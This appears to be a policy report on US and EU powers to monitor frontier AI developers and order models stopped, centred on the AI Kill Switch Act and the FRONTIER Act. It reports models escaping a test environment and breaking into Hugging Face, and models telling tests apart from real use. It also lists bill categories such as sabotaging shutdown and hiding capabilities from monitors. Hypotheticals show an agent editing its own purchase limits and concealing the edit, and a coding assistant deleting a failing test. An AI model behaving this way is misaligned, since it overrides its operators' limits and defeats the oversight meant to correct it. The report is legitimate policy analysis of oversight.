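# Whether AI developers can be relied on to permit monitoring and obey stop commands from a government agency

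## What relying on a developer to be watched and to stop involves

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains and runs the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models. These models can write text, produce software and carry out tasks on a computer. Plans for government oversight generally assume that these companies will permit monitoring and obey stop orders. Monitoring here means any arrangement that lets outsiders see what a company's models do, such as tests before release, logs and inspections. A stop order is a legally binding command from an agency to restrict, suspend or shut down a model.

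Both assumptions became practical questions in the United States in 2026. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from two new Anthropic models, and the company withdrew them from everyone (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). In July two members of the House of Representatives introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would let the Department of Homeland Security issue stop orders. The bill was still in committee in late November (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a business leaders' group that called for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Anthropic itself wrote, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the night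 of the June order, that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set by statute. But a company's support for such a power in general is weak evidence of how it will respond when an agency uses that power on its own product.

### How developers build and serve a model

A general-purpose model is a neural network, a large web of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are recorded as numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, describes how developers set these weights. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer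 refines the network using selected data and a system that rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Training a model produces essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model to produce outputs, which is called inference. Developers of closed models keep the weights on computers they own or rent, and customers never get a copy. Customers instead use the model through a website or through a programming interface, which lets another company's software send questions and receive answers. Every question passes through systems the developer controls, so the developer can log, filter or refuse it.

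The developer's staff therefore know what went into the model, what their own tests found and who is using it, and they can end the service by stopping inference or closing accounts. A government has neither this information nor this control unless the company provides it or the law requires the company to. The AI Kill Switch Act would leave developers in control of shutdown. As Anadolu Agency explained when the bill appeared, there would be no shutdown button in a government building, and Homeland Security would get no direct access to developers' servers. The department would issue the order, and the company's engineers would carry it out and confirm that they had done so.

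This arrangement works only while the developer controls every copy. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers cannot recall these models and that users can run them outside any monitored environment. An order to the developer would not reach those copies or any stolen ones.

Stopping a model also leaves its weights intact. The bill would require a company under a stop order to preserve them, along with the model's telemetry (the records a system produces about its operation, such as usage, computing load and network traffic), both of which investigators would need. But a company that still has the weights can restart the model quickly. When the Commerce Department lifted its controls on 30 June, Anthropic announced that it would begin restoring access the next day, in a notice that Willison (2026)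 reproduced. An agency that wants a model to stay off has to be able to check on it again after the shutdown is first confirmed.

### The agencies, and the difference between a commitment, a request and an order

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI (Slaughter and May, *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight*, October 2026). The agencies involved rely on general statutes and agreements with the companies, and some of the powers under discussion have only been proposed in bills.

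Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would issue stop orders. Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would write the detailed rules on which companies, models and incidents the law covers, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*. The Commerce Department already regulates exports through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI tests frontier models and is the industry's main government contact for that testing, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. In Europe, the European Commission's *European AI Office* enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The office's enforcement powers, which the law firm Wilson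 Sonsini (2026) dates from 2 August 2026, include demanding information and access to models, requiring corrective measures and imposing fines.

These bodies can obtain a developer's cooperation in three ways, and the legal position of a company that declines is different in each.

A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company chooses to make. A company that breaks a purely voluntary promise can expect criticism, but usually no penalty. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models.

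A request is a demand, without legal force, that a developer restrict or withdraw a model. For example, an official might telephone a chief executive and ask the company to hold back a launch. The company may refuse without breaking any law, but it may still comply because the same government buys its products and could regulate it later. An outside observer therefore often cannot tell whether the company was persuaded or pressured.

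A stop order legally binds the company. Anthropic received such an order in June and complied, while stating publicly that it disagreed with the reasons for it.

A company's record on one of these is weak evidence about another, and much confusion comes from treating it as more than that. Giving government testers a model before launch takes some staff time and may delay the launch. Withdrawing a product that hundreds of millions of people use would hurt the developer far more, so its cooperation with testing is weak evidence that it would withdraw a product when told to. Similarly, a company that obeyed an order under export law might not comply with a request made by telephone.

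### What there is to monitor

Monitoring can apply to four different things, and a company may be open about one of them and closed about the others.

Training is the earliest stage at which an outsider might want to monitor a developer, to know how much computing power it is using, what data it has chosen and what the unfinished model can already do. Some developers publish a good deal about this. But the public and policymakers know little about how developers built, safeguarded and tested most of the leading models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Some of that secrecy protects legitimate trade secrets.

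Internal use of AI models is harder for regulators to see than public use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) documented that developers use models internally, sometimes for a long time before releasing them to the public. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) explain that staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, built to comply with any request, and that an internal system may be able to alter experimental code or start training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do. They explain that regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist or what they are for, because these systems don't attract the user complaints, outside research and press attention that public products do. Internal systems also change continuously, without release dates, so an inspection can go out of date soon after it ends. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear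 power, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time.

An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 prompted the AI Kill Switch Act. Two of the company's models had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. One of the two was still in internal testing, so monitoring that begins on the day of release would have missed it.

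Outsiders have had their most organised access in tests before release. CAISI's evaluators often receive versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets them measure what the underlying model can do. Anthropic reported that before the launch of Fable 5, one of the two models in the June order, US and British government testers, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. But even with generous access, such testing has limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests and how they behave in the world. It adds that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous capability.

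Public use of a model leaves the fullest records, and the developer holds nearly all of them. Outside researchers can buy access and run experiments, but only the company sees all the traffic. What an investigator can find afterwards depends on what the company chose to keep. Anthropic, for instance, required customer data to be kept for 30 days with Fable 5 so that it could study attempts to get round the safeguards, and acknowledged that the policy had real drawbacks with customers.

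### Four ways reliance can fail

A government that relies on a developer can be let down in four distinct ways:

- The developer does not tell. In July 2026 the first public announcement of the break-in at Hugging Face came from Hugging Face, the victim, and only later did it emerge that the intruding agent ran on OpenAI's models.
- The developer does not let outsiders look. A company might give a regulator a summary of the risks of an internal model and withhold the test data behind it, which is all that California's law on frontier AI requires, on Kwon and Casper's reading.
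- The developer does not obey. To take an invented case, a company might receive a stop order, decide that it is unlawful and keep the model running while its lawyers go to court.
- The developer wants to obey and cannot. The June order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic, as Roll Call reported, "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", and it had to cut off every customer.

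Of these, only some versions of the first three require bad faith. For example, a company cannot report an event that its staff have not noticed. The Anthropic example is mild, since the company could still comply by doing more than the order required. A more serious case would be a model that had copied its weights to computers the developer did not control.

The evidence for each failure differs in quality. Silence is the hardest to study because a concealed incident becomes known only if someone else discovers it, so any count of known cases is a minimum. Refusals of access are easier to study because they leave traces in contracts, in complaints from testers and in the terms of the laws themselves. Researchers can observe disobedience only after an agency has given an order. Inability is partly an engineering matter, and a company or an agency could test for it in advance with a drill.

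The failures also depend on one another. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, DHS could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, meaning one of a set of events defined in the bill, such as an AI system sabotaging its own shutdown. Companies would have to report these incidents within 15 days of becoming aware of them, and in many cases DHS would have no other way to learn of them. Kwon and Casper call this kind of problem circular, because oversight requires information that only oversight could compel. Even a perfect record of obedience would therefore be weaker evidence than it seems if agencies had learned only of the incidents that companies chose to report.

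### The kinds of evidence available

Legal texts are the most reliable starting point. They set out what an agency may demand, how soon a company must comply and what penalty it faces if it does not. They cannot show that the company will comply, and a bill that Congress has not passed gives an agency no power. Economic reasoning helps predict compliance by comparing what a company loses by obeying with what it risks by refusing. These predictions are only as good as the estimates behind them, some of which are guesses, such as the value of a few weeks' lead over a competitor.

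Past orders come closest to direct evidence of whether a developer would obey. They are few, however, and a company that obeyed an order affecting one product for a few weeks might act differently if an order threatened its survival. The record of promises and access is longer and covers more companies, but it mostly shows developers cooperating on terms they had accepted. Incident reports can show how quickly a company noticed a problem, whom it told and whether its controls worked, but the developer usually writes the report or supplies the records that others use to write theirs.

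Unlike AI, other industries have decades of experience with inspectors, auditors and whistleblowers, including many cases where a company deceived them. It is a matter of judgement how far these lessons apply to AI, partly because a file of model weights is much easier to move than a reactor. Technical research on verification addresses the narrower question of whether an outsider could confirm that a model has stopped without taking the developer's word for it. A working method would reduce the need for trust, but it would not make an unwilling company install it.

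The agencies' record also matters, because a developer's willingness to stop is of little use if the agency lacks the staff to recognise a dangerous model or if officials use stop orders for other ends. A company that expects arbitrary orders also has more reason to resist them. Waiting for better evidence on all these points is also risky. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may adopt measures that do not work if they act early, but may be unprotected when harm comes if they wait.

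## What the laws and bills would let an agency order

No federal statute written for AI gives a US agency the power to order a company to shut down a model. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would create that power by adding one section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002. The bill is 15 pages long and leaves much of the detail to rules that CISA would write after enactment. Several steps in its procedure work only if the company is candid and acts promptly.

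### Who and what the AI Kill Switch Act covers

The bill before the US House of Representatives would cover a company only if it operates a "covered technology", an AI system developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. To be a "covered entity", the company must also offer the system to outsiders through a programming interface or hosted service and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. Companies that run or offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt. CISA would have to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after, so the thresholds could change.

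Because the revenue test uses the previous year's revenue, a new company whose first model became popular in the spring would stay outside the law until the following January. The tests also apply to whoever runs a model for customers, which may not be the company that trained it. A cloud company that hosts another firm's model would come under the bill only if it earned $500 million a year from that model. A developer that publishes its weights and hosts nothing would probably not be covered, because a download is hard to describe as a programming interface, a hosted service or a "similar mechanism".

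The bill is less clear about models that a company has trained but not released. Broadband Breakfast takes the covered systems to be those offered to third parties. But the wording allows a wider reading for established developers, because sales to outsiders and revenue are tests of the company, and the only test of the system is the cost of its computing power. A company that already qualifies through one product could therefore owe duties for an internal model that cost as much to develop. The sponsors' announcement, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), supports the narrower reading, because it describes the target as future incidents in which "a deployed AI model goes rogue". A company that wanted to keep an internal model hidden from DHS would have a respectable legal argument. A firm with costly models and nothing on sale would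 fall outside the bill on either reading.

### What a company would have to maintain and report

CISA would have 90 days to issue rules requiring companies to keep the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. It would also have to consider requiring graduated measures, in which a company might first slow the model's responses or cut its computing power, then disable one capability, and only later suspend the whole system. The bill tells CISA to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and a company might reduce that risk by moving services that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version.

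The bill does not require a company to rehearse a shutdown or to show DHS in advance that its shutdown mechanism works. CISA would have 180 days to publish standards for shutting systems down, but these would be voluntary. The bill also excuses any violation that results from a "technical defect" if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A shutdown mechanism that failed in an emergency might count as such a defect, and the company would then not be in violation if it fixed the mechanism in time.

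The same CISA rules would oblige a company to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Four kinds of event qualify:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
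- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples include a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights without authorisation.

The last category is very broad. Read literally, it covers a coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug it exposed. A company with millions of users might see many such events in a day, and its staff would have to decide which to report. The list is otherwise narrow, and omits the theft of model weights by a human intruder and a company's discovery that its safeguards are weak.

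All four categories exclude events during red-teaming (tests in which people attack a system to find its flaws) or "other structured testing". This exclusion may cover the incident that prompted the bill, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Arguably the incident was not red-teaming, because the bill defines that as testing in a controlled environment, and the models had left theirs before they entered Hugging Face's systems. But the bill does not define "other structured testing". OpenAI's own lawyers would have been the first to decide whether the exclusion applied, when they advised the company on whether it had to report.

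### How an order would work

The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director, could issue a stop order after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could veto the order. The order could require anything from suspending an account to a full shutdown, as long as the action was proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company would have no right to a hearing beforehand.

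The power applies only after an incident has occurred, which limits it more than the sponsors' announcement suggests. The announcement presents the bill as an answer to both the Hugging Face breach and the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic's models. Lieu wrote in an op-ed that the government had concluded those models' guardrails were too weak to prevent catastrophic cyber incidents, which is a judgement about a future danger. If no covered incident had happened yet, DHS could not have used this bill to issue the order. The bill mentions "evidence of a credible risk" only among the factors CISA is to consider when writing rules about technical capability.

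A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry, notify its operators and users where practicable, and confirm to DHS that it had carried the order out, all "as soon as practicable". The bill gives no number of hours and sets no separate deadline for the shutdown, so DHS would have to write a deadline into each order. A company might have honest reasons for delay, such as a hospital that depended on the model and needed time to switch to a substitute. Officials who did not know the company's systems well would struggle to tell such a reason from an excuse.

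Once the company had confirmed compliance, DHS would have to verify it "through audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review". This is the bill's strongest monitoring provision because the check is mandatory and can include entering the company's premises. However, the duty begins only when the company confirms, so if the company stayed silent, DHS would have to rely on its general powers of investigation. The bill also does not schedule a later check that the model is still off.

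A company that objected would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and if the Secretary did not respond, the request would count as refused. The company would also have 60 days from the order to seek review in the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit. The bill does not say whether that court could suspend the order while it considered the case. Federal courts can generally suspend agency orders, so a company with a strong legal argument might be able to restart its model before a final ruling. The bill also sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions under which DHS must lift it, which gives a company more reason to go to court.

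DHS could fine a company up to $2 million a day for violations such as a late incident report, and up to $20 million a day for violating the provisions on emergency orders. Before imposing either fine, it would have to give the company notice and a chance for a hearing. It would also have to weigh the company's culpability, its past violations, its good-faith efforts to comply and whether it disclosed the violation itself. DHS could also ask the Attorney General to file a civil suit, and a judge could order the company to comply. The bill contains no criminal penalties and no fines for individual executives. Whether the fines would deter a large developer depends on how much a shutdown would cost it.

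### A hypothetical incident, day by day

To see how long these steps could take, suppose that a company that meets both tests sells an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) and that a warehouse chain uses it to buy stock.

- **Day 0:** The agent edits a file that limits what it may buy, and hides the change from the monitoring software.
- **Day 4:** The customer complains about strange purchases. The company's support staff blame a faulty configuration.
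- **Day 10:** The company's safety team reads the logs and works out what the agent did. The company is now aware of a covered incident, and the 15-day period for reporting it begins.
- **Day 25:** The company sends its report on the last permitted day.
- **Day 27:** After consulting Commerce and the intelligence director, the Secretary orders a shutdown. The bill sets no time limit for this step, so the two days are an assumption. The company stops the model that evening.
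- **Day 28:** The company confirms that it has complied, and DHS has to begin verifying this.
- **Day 29:** The 48-hour period for a petition ends. If the company files on this day, the model stays off.
- **Day 34:** The Secretary's decision on the petition is due.
- **Day 87:** The period for going to the D.C. Circuit ends.

In this case the company breaks no rule in the bill, yet the agent runs for 17 days after the safety team understands the problem. The bill would require the company to be able to stop the model, but not to stop it before receiving an order. Most companies would probably act sooner to protect their customers, but then they would have contained the incident on their own judgement, and the stop order would have added little. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation,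 said the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against cyber intrusions. He is right under the bill's timetable, unless the company reports early or someone else raises the alarm.

A less cooperative company could cause a longer delay. Its safety team might conclude on Day 10 that the customer's instructions had been ambiguous and that the agent had pursued no unintended goal. The company would then file no report, and DHS would learn of the incident only if the customer or a journalist raised it. Or the company might report the incident, receive the order and refuse to comply. DHS could then seek up to $200 million for ten days of noncompliance, but it would have to hold a hearing before collecting any of it. It would be faster for the Attorney General to ask a federal judge for an emergency order, but the model would keep running until the judge ruled.

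### How far subpoenas and investigations fill the gaps

The bill would let DHS subpoena documents and testimony, question people under oath and investigate inside the United States and, where other laws allow, abroad. DHS could use these powers without an incident report or an order. After the customer's complaint on Day 4, for instance, it could have demanded the agent's logs and questioned the engineers. General federal law also makes it a crime to knowingly lie to a government agency, so a false report or a false confirmation would expose individual employees to prosecution. Employees who stay silent face less personal risk, because they can say that nobody had yet recognised the event as a covered incident.

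A subpoena is most useful to an agency that already suspects something. It produces documents and answers, but DHS would need other authority to run the model itself, watch live traffic or station inspectors at the company before an order. The company may also have deleted the records already, because its duty to preserve telemetry begins only with an order. If the company in the example deleted customer records after 30 days, the retention period that Anthropic set for Fable 5, the logs from Day 0 would be due for deletion on Day 30, three days after the order. If the consultations in Washington had taken a week, DHS would have lost those logs.

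Employees could also alert DHS, but the bill neither creates a channel for them nor protects them from retaliation. Lieu cosponsors a separate House bill on AI whistleblowers (H.R. 3460). It went to committee in May 2025, and by late November 2026 the committee had not held a session to amend and vote on it, according to Broadband Breakfast. The public would have little chance to check the companies' reports, because the AI Kill Switch Act would exempt the non-public information in them from freedom-of-information laws.

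### The FRONTIER Act

A second House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) (H.R. 9925), would close several of these gaps. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act. It would give the Secretary of Commerce, advised by a new Under Secretary for AI Security, the power to stop models.

Its reporting deadlines are shorter. A frontier developer would have to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. This wording makes it harder for a company to delay the deadline by leaving an internal investigation unfinished. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it. Reportable incidents include unauthorised access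 to model weights and loss of control of a model, with no exception for loss of control during testing. In the warehouse example, a report based on the safety team's findings would be due on Day 13 instead of Day 25, if the incident met this bill's definitions.

The FRONTIER Act would also give the government sources of information besides the developer's own reports. Members of the public could report incidents confidentially. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization". The verifier would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would send the Under Secretary an assessment at least every six months. If it found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary.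 Its checks would cover internal use of models as well as public products. However, developers could wait to retain a verifier until up to a year after the government licensed the first one with room to take on work.

The Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use without waiting for an incident, but only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model helps to create a weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The agent that bought too much warehouse stock would fall far short of this threshold. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification,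 welcomed the bill but asked Congress to let the government act before a catastrophe is imminent. Even if Congress passed both bills, neither agency could stop a model that had weak safeguards but had caused no incident and posed no imminent catastrophic risk.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, though the Secretary could skip this if the danger was too imminent. The order would take effect on delivery and state a timeline for compliance and the conditions for lifting it. It would lapse after 45 days at most. If the developer asked for a hearing within 10 days, the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days and would bear the burden of proof. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on fresh findings. Courts could block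 a provisional order only on constitutional grounds and could set aside a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

Orders would cover modified versions of a model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not evade an order by making small changes to a system and renaming it. The penalty for violations would be up to $10 million a day, half the maximum in the AI Kill Switch Act. But anyone who wilfully violated an order, including an executive, could also face up to 10 years in prison.

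Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep a working means of shutdown and require the government to verify each shutdown. The two bills may also conflict. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to that procedure. The AI Kill Switch Act does not refer to it. If both bills passed as introduced, a company that received a DHS order during an emergency could argue that the order was unenforceable.

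### Other powers to monitor or stop a model

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and to hand over materials such as code, training data and weights on request. A developer that did not comply could not lawfully deploy its system, whereas under the AI Kill Switch Act a company that withholds information keeps its model running.

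In the European Union, Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and information from providers of general-purpose models. Article 92 lets the Commission, or independent experts it appoints, evaluate a model through programming interfaces or source code. Under Article 93 it can "request" that a provider reduce a risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 allows fines for refusing, so such a request has the force of a stop order. The order would apply only to the European market, and a provider could withdraw a model there while continuing to run it elsewhere.

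California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have passed laws on frontier AI safety. The California and New York laws both rely on published safety plans and incident reports. According to Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act as introduced would bring all three under federal law (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Reports and access | Power to stop a model | Maximum penalty |
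|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | House bill, in committee | Incident report in 15 days; subpoenas; inspection after the company confirms a shutdown | Yes, after a covered incident | $2 million a day; $20 million a day for violations involving emergency orders |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | House bill, under revision | Incident report in 72 hours; licensed verifiers at the largest developers | Yes, on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk | $10 million a day for defying an order; prison for wilful violations |
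| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Senate bill, not enacted | Federal testing; code, data and weights on request | Yes, by a ban on deployment without compliance | No upper limit; at least $1 million a day |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 to 93 and 101 | In force; the Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Documents, information and evaluation of the model | Yes, by restriction, withdrawal or recall | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
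| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Incident report in 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life; summaries of internal risk assessments | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Incident report in 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The EU AI Act is the only one of these measures that is in force and lets an agency stop a model. An American agency that wanted to stop one in December 2026 would have to use a law written for another purpose, as the Commerce Department did with export controls in June. In his op-ed, Lieu called the controls a "blunt trade instrument" and complained that they offered no options between doing nothing and a shutdown with worldwide effects. The existing American requirements to report AI incidents come from state laws. California's gives companies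 15 days to report, as the AI Kill Switch Act would.

### The bill's prospects and the developers' positions

The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress on 3 January 2027. If it does not pass by then, it lapses and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress could not rush AI legislation (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026).

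The bill's chances may be better in the new Congress. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and in January Lieu will become chair of the House Democratic caucus, the party's fourth-ranking House post. Moran, the bill's Republican sponsor, will co-chair a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members, according to Lau and colleagues. But to become law, the bill also needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain under divided government.

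The AI Kill Switch Act also has to compete with other AI bills for Congress's attention. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, note that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would expand incident reporting and override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lieu himself is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Congress could easily pass rules on audits and incident reports and leave the power to issue stop orders for later.

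The developers have said little in public about the AI Kill Switch Act. The sponsors' announcement names advocacy groups such as ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation as supporters, but no AI companies. OpenAI did not immediately respond when a reporter asked about the bill, according to *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*. Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to the Greek outlet Newsbeast's *Πανικός για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μετά το περιστατικό με την OpenAI*. A month earlier, its co-founder Jack Clark had told the BBC that the AI industry had an accelerator but no brake pedal and that he wanted stronger government controls, but his remarks do not commit Anthropic to supporting this bill.

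OpenAI has been more specific about inspection. In September its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company could support the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent verification. Politico described this as OpenAI's first endorsement of a specific federal mandate for outside evaluators, according to Diario Libre's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind apoyan auditorías externas obligatorias para la IA* (2026). The endorsement did not extend to the section of the bill that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model.

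## What incentives predict about compliance

A law can give an agency the power to issue a stop order, but the company still has to carry the order out. Economists usually treat that decision as a comparison of costs and gains. Gary Becker set out the standard version in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). In his account, a company that cares only about money complies when

p × F > G

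A company's incentive to comply depends on what it gains by disobeying, the size of the penalty, and the chance that the agency detects the violation and collects the penalty. Suppose that breaking a rule would save a company $10 million and the fine is $50 million. The company complies only if it thinks the chance of paying the fine is above 20%.

For a stop order, G is mainly the revenue the company keeps by leaving the model running, minus the running costs it would have saved by turning it off. Those savings may be small. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to rent chips and servers, and owes this money whatever happens to its business. If it turned a model off, it could use the idle chips for other models or for research, but it would still have to pay for them.

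### The fines compared with developers' revenue

The maximum fine in the AI Kill Switch Act, $20 million a day, equals the daily revenue of a model that earns $7.3 billion a year. For a company at the bill's revenue threshold of $500 million a year, the fine is about 15 times daily revenue. For the largest developers, it is a fraction of daily revenue, though their exact revenue is uncertain.

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in late September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion, an unconfirmed figure from unnamed sources. Reuters' *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports* relays a newer, lower figure from the newspaper of $50 billion a year at the end of November, which Reuters could not verify. Both figures are run rates, which project recent sales over a full year. For revenue already earned, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly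 50% to US$10 billion* reports $10 billion for OpenAI in the third quarter, from an unnamed source, and about $17 billion for Anthropic. It also notes that the two companies have calculated revenue differently.

| Revenue | Revenue per day | $20 million as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest covered developer, $500 million a year | $1.4 million | about 15 times |
| A model earning $7.3 billion a year | $20 million | equal |
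| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $109 million | 18% |
| OpenAI, run rate at the end of November | $137 million | 15% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $185 million | 11% |
| OpenAI, run rate reported in September | $192 million | 10% |

The OpenAI and Anthropic figures cover whole companies, but an order might stop only one model. Some customers would then move to the same company's other models, so the company would lose less than the stopped model had earned. An order against a developer's newest models could still affect most of its sales. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old. If a model earns most of its money in its first six months, an 18-day stop would take away about a tenth of that period and a 90-day stop half.

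If fines were the only penalty, a large developer could rationally keep a successful model running after being ordered to stop it. Suppose the model brings in $100 million a day and turning it off would save $30 million in running costs. Obeying would then cost the developer $70 million a day, while disobeying would cost $20 million, the maximum fine. This holds even though a fine of that size could consume a large developer's entire profit. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's prospectus for its stock market listing, puts its adjusted operating margin at 11% on third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, which is a profit of roughly $20 million a day.

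### Costs beyond the fine

Fines are only part of what a company risks by defying an order. If the Attorney General sued, a judge could issue an injunction (a court order to stop), and a company that ignored it would be in contempt of court. Judges can keep raising contempt fines until a company obeys, even past the bill's daily limit, and can jail executives who refuse. An injunction therefore makes F much larger, although the company gains the time the government takes to get one.

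Criminal penalties can also send executives to prison, whereas shareholders bear the cost of a corporate fine. Of the two House bills, only the FRONTIER Act includes prison sentences, and it would add a criminal fine of up to $1 million, according to the website PolicyRisk. An executive willing to spend $20 million a day of the company's money might still obey to avoid even a small chance of prison.

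The government is also a customer, so it can put pressure on a company by withdrawing contracts, whether or not the company has broken the law. In February 2026 President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Defense Department designated the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic had refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), but it had not broken a safety rule. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it might lose material revenue as a result of the government's actions, according to *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026). The threat of such losses may make a company more likely to agree to an informal request, but it rewards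 staying on good terms with officials more than safety.

Employees can also discourage a developer from defying the government by threatening to quit, since the developer depends on engineers whom its rivals would gladly hire. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. In that case, the staff used their power against a board that was trying to control the company's leadership. Employees who own shares also lose money when a product goes offline. A staff revolt is most likely to support a stop order if the employees think the model is dangerous.

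In purely financial terms, reputation matters more than fines. Bloomberg reports that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. A 1% fall in that value would be $14 billion, equal to the maximum daily fine for 700 days. Openly defying a safety order could easily cost a company that much if customers began to regard it as reckless or expected a court to shut down its service.

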